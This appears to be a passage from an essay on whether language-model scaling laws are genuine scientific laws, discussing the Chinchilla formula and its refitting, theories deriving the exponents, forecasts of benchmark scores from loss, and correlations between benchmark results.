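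## The scaling law for training loss

The strongest candidate for a law in the study of language models relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of its training text. Researchers can measure all three quantities, the law has published constants, and several groups have tried to derive it. A bare label such as "can add" has no constants and doesn't relate measurable quantities, so it gives researchers no comparable relation to derive.

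A model's error on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its loss is the average of these errors. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about e⁻², or 14 per cent. Developers usually go through the training text only once, so the training loss is close to the loss on new text.

### How researchers found it

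In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu reported that the error of neural networks falls as a power law in the amount of training data. In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, called the exponent. If the part of the loss above some floor falls as D^−0.3, where D is the amount of data, each doubling of D reduces that part by about 19 per cent. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of language models follows power laws in model size, data and computing power. They concluded that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text.

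Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they concluded that model size and training text should grow at roughly the same rate. They also fitted the losses of their models with a formula that has since become standard:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The other five symbols are constants that researchers fit to the data. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text. Hoffmann's team thought it should correspond to the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability of the language itself. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text. The exponents α and β determine how fast these losses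 shrink as N and D grow, and the coefficients A and B set their overall scale.

Part of the disagreement with Kaplan came from what each team counted as a parameter. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small two-layer networks on ordinary text. Their result was close to Hoffmann's when they counted the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers, and close to Kaplan's when they left them out.

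### A prediction, and a correction

To test their conclusion, Hoffmann's team trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their published constants, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still quotes, are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

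These constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from the plots in Hoffmann's paper and found that the published formula did not fit them. Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded the constants enough to bias the predictions. The paper's error margins were also so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, when the team had probably done fewer than 500. Barkeshli and his co-authors later refitted the formula to the reconstructed data. The table compares the two sets of constants and shows what each implies for Chinchilla.

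| | Published in 2022 | Refitted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.817 |
| A, α | 406.4, 0.34 | 477.8, 0.347 |
| B, β | 410.7, 0.28 | 2,143.6, 0.367 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.082 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.074 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Best size for the same computing power | 32 billion | 74 billion |
| Best amount of text | 3.0 trillion tokens | 1.3 trillion tokens |

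The new constants barely change the predicted loss, but they greatly change the model size that developers should choose. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed compute budget fixes the product ND. Minimizing the predicted loss under that constraint gives the condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β, which yields the last two rows of the table. Under the old constants, the optimal model is less than half the size of Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann's team built. Under the new ones, it is roughly the size of Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the corrected fit also agreed with the team's two other methods for choosing the size, which did not use the formula. A large error in the constants can go unnoticed because the loss changes so little near the optimum. By the new constants, the smaller, 32-billion-parameter model would have had a loss of 1.98, less than 0.01 worse than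 Chinchilla's.

### What changes the coefficients and what changes the exponents

Some changes to a model seem to affect only the coefficients. Diffusion language models, which refine many positions of a text at once instead of writing one token after another, have exponents similar to Chinchilla's. Yet *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) recommends training them on 2.2 to 6.7 times more text, with a correspondingly smaller model. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) reports that Muon, a newer training algorithm, appears to speed up learning by a constant factor while leaving the exponent about the same.

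Other changes alter the exponents. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer networks on a series of increasingly realistic texts. The exponent for model size was about 0.98 for the simplest text, in which each token depended only on the one before it. It fell to 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer language model and to 0.50 for text from a two-layer one. The exponent for data stayed near 0.5. They also have preliminary evidence that the model-size exponent for ordinary English rises from about 0.35 to 0.5 under a different rule for scaling the initial weights and learning rates with the network's width.

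A fitting error can look like a real difference between datasets. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) compared two of Hoffmann's estimates for the same computing budget. The best model size was 40 billion parameters with one collection of web text and 73 billion with another, but the first estimate came from the faulty fit. With the refitted constants, the formula gives about 73 billion for the first collection too, so there may be no real difference between them.

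The formula itself is also only approximate. It has a single exponent for data, β, but when Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each model size in the Chinchilla data, the exponent mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. They also trained a small neural network to predict the loss from N and D. It had nearly half the error of the formula on runs not used to fit either one, and they recommend no longer using the formula to predict loss. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula in which model size and data interact, as they do in one of Kaplan's. On one large collection of runs, its error was about a third of the standard formula's when extrapolating to larger models, and less than half when extrapolating to more data.

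None of this makes it less of a law in Schaffner's sense, since he expected scientists to derive a corrected version of the original. But it does mean that they should try to derive the general pattern, a power law above a floor, rather than the exact numbers in the 2022 formula.

### Early derivations from the shape of the data

Loss, size and data already belong to the engineer's description of a network. The law is therefore like Galileo's law of falling bodies, which Newton could take up without bridge principles for new terms. What remains is Nagel's other condition, derivability. (The researchers who work on this do not present it as a question about Nagel, and the comparison with that condition is an application of it.)

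*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) was one of the first general attempts to explain the law. A photograph contains thousands of numbers, but far fewer would be enough to describe how natural photographs differ from one another. Suppose d numbers are enough, so the data lie on a d-dimensional surface, called a manifold. With D training examples spread over it, the distance from a new case to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so halving the distance takes 2^d times as many examples. If the network fits roughly straight lines between examples, its error grows as the square of this distance. The loss typically grows as the square of the error, so it falls as D^(−4/d).

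Bahri and colleagues tested this with pairs of networks, a "teacher" that generated the data and a "student" that learned from it. They set d by choosing the teacher's number of inputs, and the exponents closely matched 4/d. On standard image collections the match was "less clear". They confirmed that the exponent depends on the inputs, since adding noise to the images changed it but merging the categories the network had to tell apart did not. Language models present a further difficulty, because text is a string of separate tokens and, as Barkeshli and colleagues point out, has no obvious smooth surface of this kind.

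In a second family of theories, a network learns many separate subtasks, the most useful first. If the usefulness of the subtasks follows a power law, so does the loss. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, tried to derive both accounts from one model of data. Brill connects cases that call for the same behaviour and asks how large the connected clusters become when the connections are random. Near a critical density of connections, cluster sizes follow a power law, and each cluster works as a subtask. Above that density, one giant cluster dominates and works as Bahri's surface. Brill tested the theory only on artificial data.

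### Two statistics of language

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) went further than these attempts by predicting exponents for real text without adjusting any constants to fit the learning curves. They addressed only how loss depends on the amount of data when neither model size nor computing power limits it.

Their theory takes two measurements from a body of text. The first is how much easier it becomes to guess the next token when one knows more of the preceding ones. The remaining uncertainty, above a floor, falls as n^−γ when one knows the previous n tokens. The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, which is as n^−κ. (Cagnetta and colleagues write β for κ.)

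In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√P. A real correlation stands out only if n^−κ is larger than that, which means only at distances up to about

n* = P^(1/(2κ))

More text lets the network make use of words further back. Suppose it quickly learns to make good use of everything within the distance n*. What then limits the loss is the uncertainty left to someone who knows only the last n* tokens, which is (n*)^−γ. Substituting for n* gives

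excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2κ))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both statistics in TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories, γ = 0.325 and κ = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. For WikiText, γ = 0.265 and κ = 0.94, which gives an exponent of 0.141 ± 0.025. Doubling the training text should therefore remove about 12 per cent of the excess loss on TinyStories and 9 per cent on WikiText.

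They then trained models from scratch on increasing amounts of text from each dataset, using two versions of the GPT-2 design on both and a LLaMA-style design on TinyStories. The measured exponents were compatible with the predictions over most of the range. The theory also predicts that the separate learning curves for short and long contexts will become one curve after a suitable rescaling, and they very nearly did. This second result fits Nagel's view that a reducing theory should yield more than the law it was built to explain.

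The prediction may be partly circular, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained networks and then used it to predict how the loss of such networks falls. They estimated it this way because counting every long sequence of tokens is impractical. They reply that γ is the same across different designs, including one that looks up token sequences in the text and is not a neural network. This agreement is fairly reassuring, much as it was when physicists checked the mean energy of molecules through viscosity as well as temperature.

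A more serious limit is that nobody has tested the theory at the scale of commercial training, which uses trillions of tokens and contexts of 100,000 or more. In these experiments n* reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. In WikiText, the correlations also follow one power law at short distances and another at longer ones, and the prediction uses only the short-distance law. The theory doesn't explain the coefficients or the effect of model size.

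### Power laws without power laws in the data

The derivation from language statistics starts from two power laws in the text. Barkeshli and colleagues built a case where a power law in the loss could not come from power laws in the data. They made a random network of 8,192 points with about 50,000 links and generated sequences by walking from point to point, choosing each link with equal chance. The correlations in these sequences fade exponentially, and neither the walk nor the network contains a power law. They then trained two-layer transformers, the design behind most language models, to predict the next point.

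The loss still fell as a power law, with an average exponent of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. An exponential curve fitted much worse, with about seven times the squared error for model size and over twenty times for data. The explanation that Cagnetta and colleagues give for text can't apply here, because the next step of the walk depends only on the current point, so a longer context doesn't help. Something else can therefore produce the same kind of law, though this does not refute their theory of text.

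Liu and Gore claim to know what that something is. They argue that the exponents of current language models come from how the models are built, and that the text mostly affects the coefficients. They borrow the idea of a *universality class* from physics, where very different materials can share the same exponents near a phase transition. Their formula is

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

where τ measures how far training has gone, m is the width of the network (how many numbers it uses to represent each token) and ℓ is its number of layers. L₀ is the irreducible loss, and the three c's are coefficients.

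The first term comes from the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. As the probabilities concentrate on a few tokens, the corrections that drive learning shrink, which slows the fall of the loss to the one-third power of τ. The second term arises because a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. A wider network reduces this interference. The third arises because many layers do similar work and average out each other's errors.

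The usual law follows from this formula. A network has about 12m²ℓ parameters. At the best ratio of width to depth, m and ℓ both grow as N^(1/3), so the loss from limited size falls as N^(−1/3). When a developer uses each token once, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of text, and the loss from limited data falls as D^(−1/3). The refitted Chinchilla exponents, 0.347 and 0.367, are close to one third.

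This is suggestive, but Liu and Gore are proposing a hypothesis that they concede needs more verification. Their main fits hold the exponents fixed at the predicted values and leave out models with too little training. Barkeshli and colleagues also found exponents of 0.3 to 0.6 within the same Chinchilla data, which is hard to reconcile with a single value unless the smaller runs have not yet reached the range where the theory applies.

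### Several derivations of one law

Balmer's formula can be derived from both Bohr's model and quantum mechanics, which is not a problem because quantum mechanics replaced Bohr's model. The current theories of scaling, however, compete with each other and give different exponents. The language statistics give 0.14 to 0.19 for data, and the universality argument gives one third.

If power laws in text, smooth surfaces, random clusters and the softmax can all produce a power law in the loss, then deriving a power law is only weak evidence for a theory. The theory also has to get the exponent right, and preferably something else that its rivals get wrong. Nagel also required independent support for the assumptions of the reducing theory, so a valid deduction from false assumptions about networks would not count as a reduction.

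Liu and Gore suggest that both theories may be right, about different stages of training. The statistics of the text would matter early on, while the model spreads its probabilities widely, and the one-third law would apply later, once those probabilities are concentrated. If so, the scaling law is two laws with separate derivations, as in the local reductions that Lewis and Kim proposed for pain. The two groups may also mean different things by "data". Cagnetta and colleagues study what happens when text is scarce. Liu and Gore treat the amount of text mainly as a measure of the number of training steps, so training on the same text again could lower the loss further if the text is varied enough.

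One could test this by training the same design for a long time on texts with different values of γ and κ. If the first theory is right, the exponents should vary with these values, whereas under the second they should all end up near one third. Until someone does this at a realistic scale, the fairest conclusion is that there are serious candidates for a reduction but none is established.

### The comparison with Kepler and Boyle

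*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues that a theory is emerging, but it also says that no framework can yet predict the exponents reliably across realistic settings, though it counts the work of Cagnetta and colleagues as progress. It bases its optimism on the history of physics. Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Boyle's law of gases began as regularities in measurements, and physicists found the deeper principles later. The paper predicts the same for neural networks and calls the coming theory "learning mechanics".

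Their best example may be a less famous law. During training, each step moves the weights downhill on the loss surface by an amount that depends on the learning rate η. Researchers noticed that when networks train on all their data at each step, the sharpest curvature of this surface tends to rise to about 2/η and stay there. Within a few years, theorists had a quantitative explanation of why it stays there. Beyond 2/η, the weights begin to oscillate, and the oscillations push them towards flatter regions. Nobody has fully explained the initial rise.

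The historical argument is weaker than the example, because the list contains only successes. Eighteenth-century astronomers also had the Titius–Bode law, a simple formula for the planets' distances from the sun. It fitted the known planets and then Uranus. Before Neptune was discovered, it might have looked as good a candidate for explanation as Kepler's laws, but it failed badly for Neptune. The scaling law has the advantage that researchers can test it by training new networks at will, whereas astronomers had to wait for the discovery of another planet.

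The comparison with Kepler also fits Liu and Gore's theory better than the rival theory from Cagnetta and colleagues. The exponent in Kepler's third law is the same for every planet, and if Liu and Gore are right, the exponents of the scaling law are constant in a similar way. If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, an exponent is more like the stiffness of a spring, which one has to measure for each spring before using Hooke's law.

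### The law and the four tests

The scaling law holds for untested models. Before Chinchilla, DeepMind's largest language model was Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The refitted formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and trained on almost five times as much text. Chinchilla did predict text better. The comparison also tests the law under intervention in Woodward's sense, since developers set N and D and can change either while holding the other fixed.

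Most exceptions to the law can be tested or predicted. Researchers routinely discard runs with poor settings, and Barkeshli and colleagues dropped five of the 245 Chinchilla runs for this reason. They define the loss in the law as the lowest that any choice of training settings would give, so this explanation can be tested by retraining with better settings, which should bring the loss down to the curve. Cagnetta and colleagues predict where their version of the law should fail. When n* approaches the longest context that the model can read, more text should stop helping at the predicted rate. The variation of β with model size is harder to explain away, since nobody predicted it from the formula.

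As of October 2026, theorists can derive some of the exponents under assumptions that others dispute, but they cannot derive the coefficients. Physicists were in a similar position with Boyle's law in 1700. Newton had derived it by assuming that gas particles repel each other with a force inversely proportional to their distance, an assumption physicists discarded when they adopted the kinetic theory.

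The law fails only the test of whether capability labels occur in it. It relates loss to parameters and tokens, and does not mention "reasoning" or "coding". Deriving it would reduce a law about how well networks predict text, and we would need further laws to get from there to any test score. The subtasks in theories like Brill's come closest to capabilities, because a network learns to do them. But Brill identifies subtasks by which cases call for the same function, and nobody has shown that a label such as "arithmetic" corresponds to one subtask or to any definite collection of them.

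## From training loss to benchmark scores

A developer planning a new model wants to know how it will do on tests, and a predicted loss doesn't answer that. Many developers therefore forecast a *downstream score*, which is a model's result on a benchmark task, in two steps. They use a scaling law to predict the model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. Then they convert the loss into a score with another curve, which they have fitted to the losses and scores of smaller models. A common choice is the logistic curve,

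score = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

where L is the loss. While the loss is high, the score stays near b, roughly what a model gets by guessing. It climbs as the loss falls past L₀ and levels off near a + b. The constant k sets how steep the climb is.

In Nagel's scheme this curve would be a bridge principle between loss and scores. If it holds, a law relating scores to size and data follows by substitution. (The comparison with Nagel is an application of his scheme. The researchers who fit these curves want forecasts.)

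A small error in the loss can become a large error in the score. The published constants of the loss formula predict a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla, and the refitted ones predict 1.97. On a multiple-choice test with four options, using the invented curve values a = 0.75, b = 0.25, k = 10 and L₀ = 2.0, these losses would give predicted scores of 73 and 68 per cent. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, object to the two-step method because the errors of each step compound.

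### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to tasks on which small models did no better than chance while much larger ones did well. They called such abilities *emergent*. These abilities are hard to forecast because the small models' scores show no trend to extend. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring rule could make a gradual improvement in the models look sudden.

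Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the benchmark gives credit only if all ten are right, and errors are independent. A model that gets each token right with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

The model improves a great deal between 0.50 and 0.80 while the score hardly moves, but the score then rises by 55 points between 0.90 and 0.99. Someone who plotted only the scores might think the model had suddenly acquired an ability.

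The same arithmetic gives a link between loss and score that nobody has to fit. The loss on each token is ℓ = −log p, so p¹⁰ equals e^(−10ℓ). This bridge principle follows from the scoring rule and the assumption about errors. If ℓ, the loss on the correct answer, also falls towards zero as a power law in computing power C, then the score Q obeys

−log Q = A/C^α

Krajewski and colleagues use this formula, though they chose it because it fitted their data. They predict scores directly from computing power, without using the loss, for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to the smaller runs, and used it to predict scores for runs with up to 6.7 times more computing power. The average error over twelve benchmarks was about two percentage points, though on GSM8K it was 5.6. A and α have to be fitted separately for each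 benchmark.

The derivation has gaps. Half of the twelve benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, where the score also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options. Even the average loss on the correct answers does not determine the expected score. Suppose a test has two questions. A model whose total loss on each correct answer is 1 gets each question right with probability e⁻¹, so its expected score is 37 per cent. A model with a loss of 0 on one answer and 2 on the other has the same average loss, but its expected score is 57 per cent.

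Some irregularity also remains after a change of metric. Raising a number to the tenth power never turns an improvement into a decline, so the ten-token argument cannot explain why larger models do worse than smaller ones on some tasks. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, review the dispute and conclude that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. They cite a 2024 paper by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, who linked sudden improvements to the point where the loss falls below a threshold.

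More recently, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a trend among models that score near zero. They made benchmarks easier by degrees, for example by putting a worked solution in the prompt with some of its words masked. On GSM8K, the models in one series scored near zero until their training used about 10²² arithmetic operations. With half the words of the solution visible, models trained with about a thousandth as many operations scored above 7 per cent. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and extra help acted much like extra scale, so the researchers could fit one curve to scale and help together, then set the help to zero to forecast the score without help.

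In one version, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token. When fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, this version predicted the score of a model trained with a thousand times as many to within three points of the actual 25.9 per cent. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models missed by 13 points. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. So at least some emergent abilities develop gradually, even though the plain score doesn't show it. The method still needs a separate fit for each family and benchmark.

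### Eighteen tasks out of forty-six

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often the conversion from loss to score works. They reanalyzed data from Samir Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of different sizes on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. The tasks included HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can identify the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

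Lourie and his co-authors sorted the tasks by how scores changed as the loss fell. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as exponentiating it. Eighteen of the 46 tasks (39 per cent) were predictable. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

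The paper gives no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another reader of the same plots might count a few more or fewer tasks. The count also leaves out tasks whose scores follow a regular curve of a different shape. The scores that stayed flat and then shot up follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve like the logistic. Lourie and colleagues set these tasks apart because a sigmoid is hard to extrapolate from its flat end. That is a problem for forecasting, but a sigmoid is as good evidence of a law as a straight line.

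Their examples of trends that changed with the setting are more worrying. To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure every model's loss on the same validation corpus. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4, a collection of filtered web pages, and on RedPajama, a broader mixture, fell on the same curve when C4 was also the validation corpus. When the researchers measured loss on computer code instead, training on C4 appeared much better. On CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage, RedPajama looked better when the validation corpus was C4 and worse when it was code.

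Both comparisons used the same test scores and differed only in the scale on the horizontal axis. RedPajama contains a lot of code, so its models probably had a lower loss on code without a matching gain at answering questions about a passage. That would explain the reversal, but it also means that "the loss" is not a single quantity, so anyone stating a law about loss and scores has to name the text on which they measure the loss. Physicists can use different thermometers because they know the laws connecting their readings, but nobody has comparable laws for every pair of validation corpora.

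Lourie and colleagues also compared Gadre's results with a separate set of models from Ian Magnusson and colleagues, which had been tested on ten of the same tasks. They measured the loss of 200 saved versions of these models on C4 so that they could plot both sets on the same horizontal axis. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction as the loss fell in Gadre's data but followed a clean trend in Magnusson's. Gadre's version of the test offered fewer answer choices, and the prompts and model designs also differed. BoolQ scores showed a trend in Gadre's data but not in Magnusson's, because Magnusson's models covered too narrow a range of losses for a trend to show.

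CommonsenseQA is harder to reconcile with a law. If changing the number of answer choices or the wording of the prompt can change the shape of the curve, the law describes only one way of giving the test. The paper allows that forecasts could improve, and compares them with early neural networks, which were unreliable to train until researchers learned how.

### The same loss from different networks

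*Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener et al., 2024) proposed predicting a model's loss on one body of text from its loss on another, using a power law with a floor for each text. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues applied this to benchmarks in *LLMs on the Line* (2025), using more than 6,000 saved versions of models. For each benchmark, they measured the loss on the correct answer, given the question. They then changed one training setting at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the old curve.

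Changing the training text shifted the curve substantially, but changing the model's size, context length or training algorithm settings had almost no effect. The method of splitting text into tokens made only a small difference. So did the architecture, even between Llama, a transformer that looks back at earlier tokens, and Mamba, which carries forward a running summary of the text. The table gives losses for models of about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens of training. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of web pages chosen for their educational content.

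| Model and training text | Average validation loss | Average loss on test answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| Llama, C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |

The two Llama models have the same average validation loss across five collections of text but differ by 0.74 on the test answers. Llama and Mamba models trained on the same text differ by at most 0.16.

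Llama and Mamba work quite differently inside, but one generalization covers both, which makes this a definite case of multiple realization. The generalization is that models trained on the same text to the same validation loss have about the same loss on the answers. A bare label such as "can add" could not supply a generalization of this form. Kim would have expected very different realizers to prevent a law from holding, but in this case they have not. The generalization also holds under intervention, since Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained many of the models themselves and deliberately changed the settings.

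In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues state the finding more strongly and call it the *perplexity–capability correspondence* (perplexity is the exponential of the loss). They write that models trained on the same text have the same capabilities if they have the same perplexity, even when nobody can predict what those capabilities will be. They checked this on six multiple-choice tests with models of 4 million to 268 million parameters, all trained on FineWeb-Edu. On each test, models of different sizes, designs and training lengths fell along a common, sometimes noisy, curve.

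This goes further than the evidence from *LLMs on the Line*, which concerns the loss on correct answers. Loss can follow a power law even when accuracy stays at chance, as happened in that study with Mamba on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The six tests do use accuracy, but very small models are likely to score near chance on the harder ones, and models that are all guessing will score about the same whatever their loss. A stronger check would use large models and tests on which scores vary widely.

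### "With the data held fixed"

The condition that the training text stay the same is easy to state in advance. A developer usually knows whether two models had the same training text, so the condition can't be invoked afterwards to excuse a failed prediction. Economists who add "other things being equal" are rarely this specific about which things they mean. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also tested most of the other obvious factors and found that they hardly matter. They name two possible exceptions. One is *weight tying*, in which a model uses the same weights to encode input tokens and to predict the next token. They suggested this exception after some models strayed from the curve, so it still needs a separate test. The other is a method that builds a deep model gradually from the layers of a smaller one.

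However, the condition is strict. Models trained on a collection called The Pile follow a slightly different curve from models trained on the same collection with duplicates removed. Large developers seldom publish their training text, and each uses its own, so the correspondence is of little use for comparing models from different companies. Most also train their models further after the main run, on conversations or by rewarding correct answers. This changes what a model can do, but it isn't part of the original training text.

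Whether this confines the law to one family of models depends on what stays the same across families. Physicists treat van der Waals' law as one law even though its constants differ between gases. The equation keeps its form, and its constants stand for the attraction and size of molecules, which physicists can investigate in other ways. The law for losses on test answers is partly similar. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the same type of curve for each training text, with different constants. Two of the constants are the lowest losses that models trained on that text could reach, one on the validation text and one on the test answers. The paper gives no such interpretation for the other two, which the researchers simply fit to the data.

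The comparison fails for benchmark scores because the form of the curve changes from task to task and the constants are just fitted to the data. A complete account would be a handbook with a separate curve for each combination of training text and test, much like the tide tables sailors used before Newton. Each curve might predict the scores of models in the same family that haven't been trained yet, which would make it lawlike over a small range.

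The correspondence itself is the more general claim that, for any training text and any test, the models lie on some curve, whatever its shape. A physicist can likewise hold that the pressure of any gas at rest depends only on its volume, temperature and amount, before knowing the formula for a particular gas. The correspondence is an empirical claim, because two models with the same training text, the same loss and very different scores would refute it. Nobody has derived it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that different architectures may learn similar internal representations because they all minimize the same loss, but they leave the question open.

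One way to loosen the condition is to measure how the training texts differ. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) predicts benchmark accuracy for models trained on different mixtures of text. It uses losses measured on many separate validation sets instead of a single loss, and needs more than 200 of them for an accurate fit. These losses replace the условие "the same data" with a list of quantities, much as molecular size and attraction replace "the same gas". A list of 200 is long for a law, but it allows predictions across different mixtures, which the simpler correspondence does not.

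### A forecaster with 19.5 million constants

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, propose that no simple family of curves fits every task and that averaging the loss discards useful information. Instead of choosing a curve, they use NeuNeu, a neural network with 19.5 million parameters, to predict a language model's future scores during training. Its inputs are the model's scores so far, the amount of computing between them, and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of validation text. For each future point, it produces a middle estimate and a range.

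Hu and colleagues trained NeuNeu on the records of 144 public training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 text collections, with scores on 66 tasks. Given the first fifth of a new run, NeuNeu predicted the remaining scores with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. Logistic curves fitted to each task had an average error of 3.56 points, even though they had access to the model's true future loss. NeuNeu also did better than the curves on larger models and on a model that was not a pure transformer. Given the start of two runs, it correctly predicted which would finish with the higher score 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with 63.7 per cent for the logistic curves.

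These results leave open whether a simple family of curves could work. NeuNeu uses the early scores of the run it is predicting, which the logistic curves don't use. When Hu and colleagues removed all information about the loss, the network still achieved about 90 per cent of the improvement. Most of the gain therefore comes from giving a flexible model the run's early scores, and a simple curve adjusted to the same scores might recover some of it. The other tenth comes from the individual token probabilities, which is consistent with the earlier example of two models with equal average loss but different scores.

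NeuNeu also predicted performance on 13 tasks that the researchers had left out of its training, with a slightly lower error than before. This would be good evidence that many tasks share a regularity, if the tasks were different enough. The 66 tasks appear to be nine benchmarks plus the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. If so, most of the 13 probably closely resembled tasks in the training data.

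Being a trained network does not rule NeuNeu out as a law, because with its weights fixed it is a function like any other, and neither Nagel nor Woodward requires a law to be short. It makes predictions about untested runs, and its intervals meant to contain 80 per cent of the true scores contained 77.6 per cent. But its main inputs are effects of the model's state, not causes of it. Altering the record of a model's early scores would change the forecast without changing the model, just as pushing a barometer's needle changes the reading without changing the weather. NeuNeu does predict the effect of further training, which is an intervention, but not what would happen if a developer changed the cause of the early scores.

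Deriving NeuNeu from a theory of language models is the greater difficulty. Hu and colleagues trained the forecaster five times from different random starting points, which produced five different sets of 19.5 million constants but nearly the same predictions. There is no reason to expect a theory to imply any one of these sets. It might imply the pattern in the scores that all five capture, but someone would first have to state that pattern. The researchers hope that examining NeuNeu's inner workings will lead to better formulas. If it does, the candidate for reduction would be such a formula rather than NeuNeu itself.

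All of these generalizations, from the logistic curve to NeuNeu, are about scores on named tests. In the perplexity–capability correspondence, one can replace "capability" with "accuracy on these multiple-choice tests" without losing anything the experiments support. A law for GSM8K scores would become a law about mathematical reasoning only if scores on other tests of mathematical reasoning rose and fell with GSM8K scores.

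## Correlations between benchmark scores

Models that score higher on one mathematics test tend to score higher on others, but also on tests of very different subjects. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on twelve tests. GSM8K scores correlated at 0.62 with scores on a set of elementary mathematics questions and at 0.75 with scores on questions about medicine and health. (A correlation of 1 means that the scores form a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 means that they show no such trend.) The mathematics set had only 51 questions, and short tests give noisier scores, which weakens their correlations. Correcting for the reliability of each test raises the correlations to about 0.72 and 0.77, so a model's GSM8K score was about as good a guide to its medical knowledge as to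 its elementary mathematics.

This suggests that models that do well on one benchmark do well on others, a law that doesn't involve loss or parameter counts. In terms of capabilities, a model that is better at mathematics is usually better at coding and medicine too. This generalization could have turned out false, unlike the conditional we got from a bare label such as "can add", which was true by definition.

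### One number for many tests

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying variable to account for it. Factor analysis, the statistical method that grew out of this work, treats each score as a sum of two parts:

z = λg + e

Here z is a model's score on one test, measured in standard deviations above or below the average model. The general factor g has one value for each model, the same on every test. The loading λ has one value for each test and measures how closely scores on that test follow g. The remainder e is specific to the test and unrelated to the remainders on other tests.

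If this is right, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72. Twelve tests form 66 pairs, so twelve loadings have to reproduce 66 correlations, and the model can easily fail. Its simplest form did fail for Ilić and Gignac, who got a good fit only after adding a smaller factor for knowledge and reading and allowing three pairs of tests to have something in common beyond the factors.

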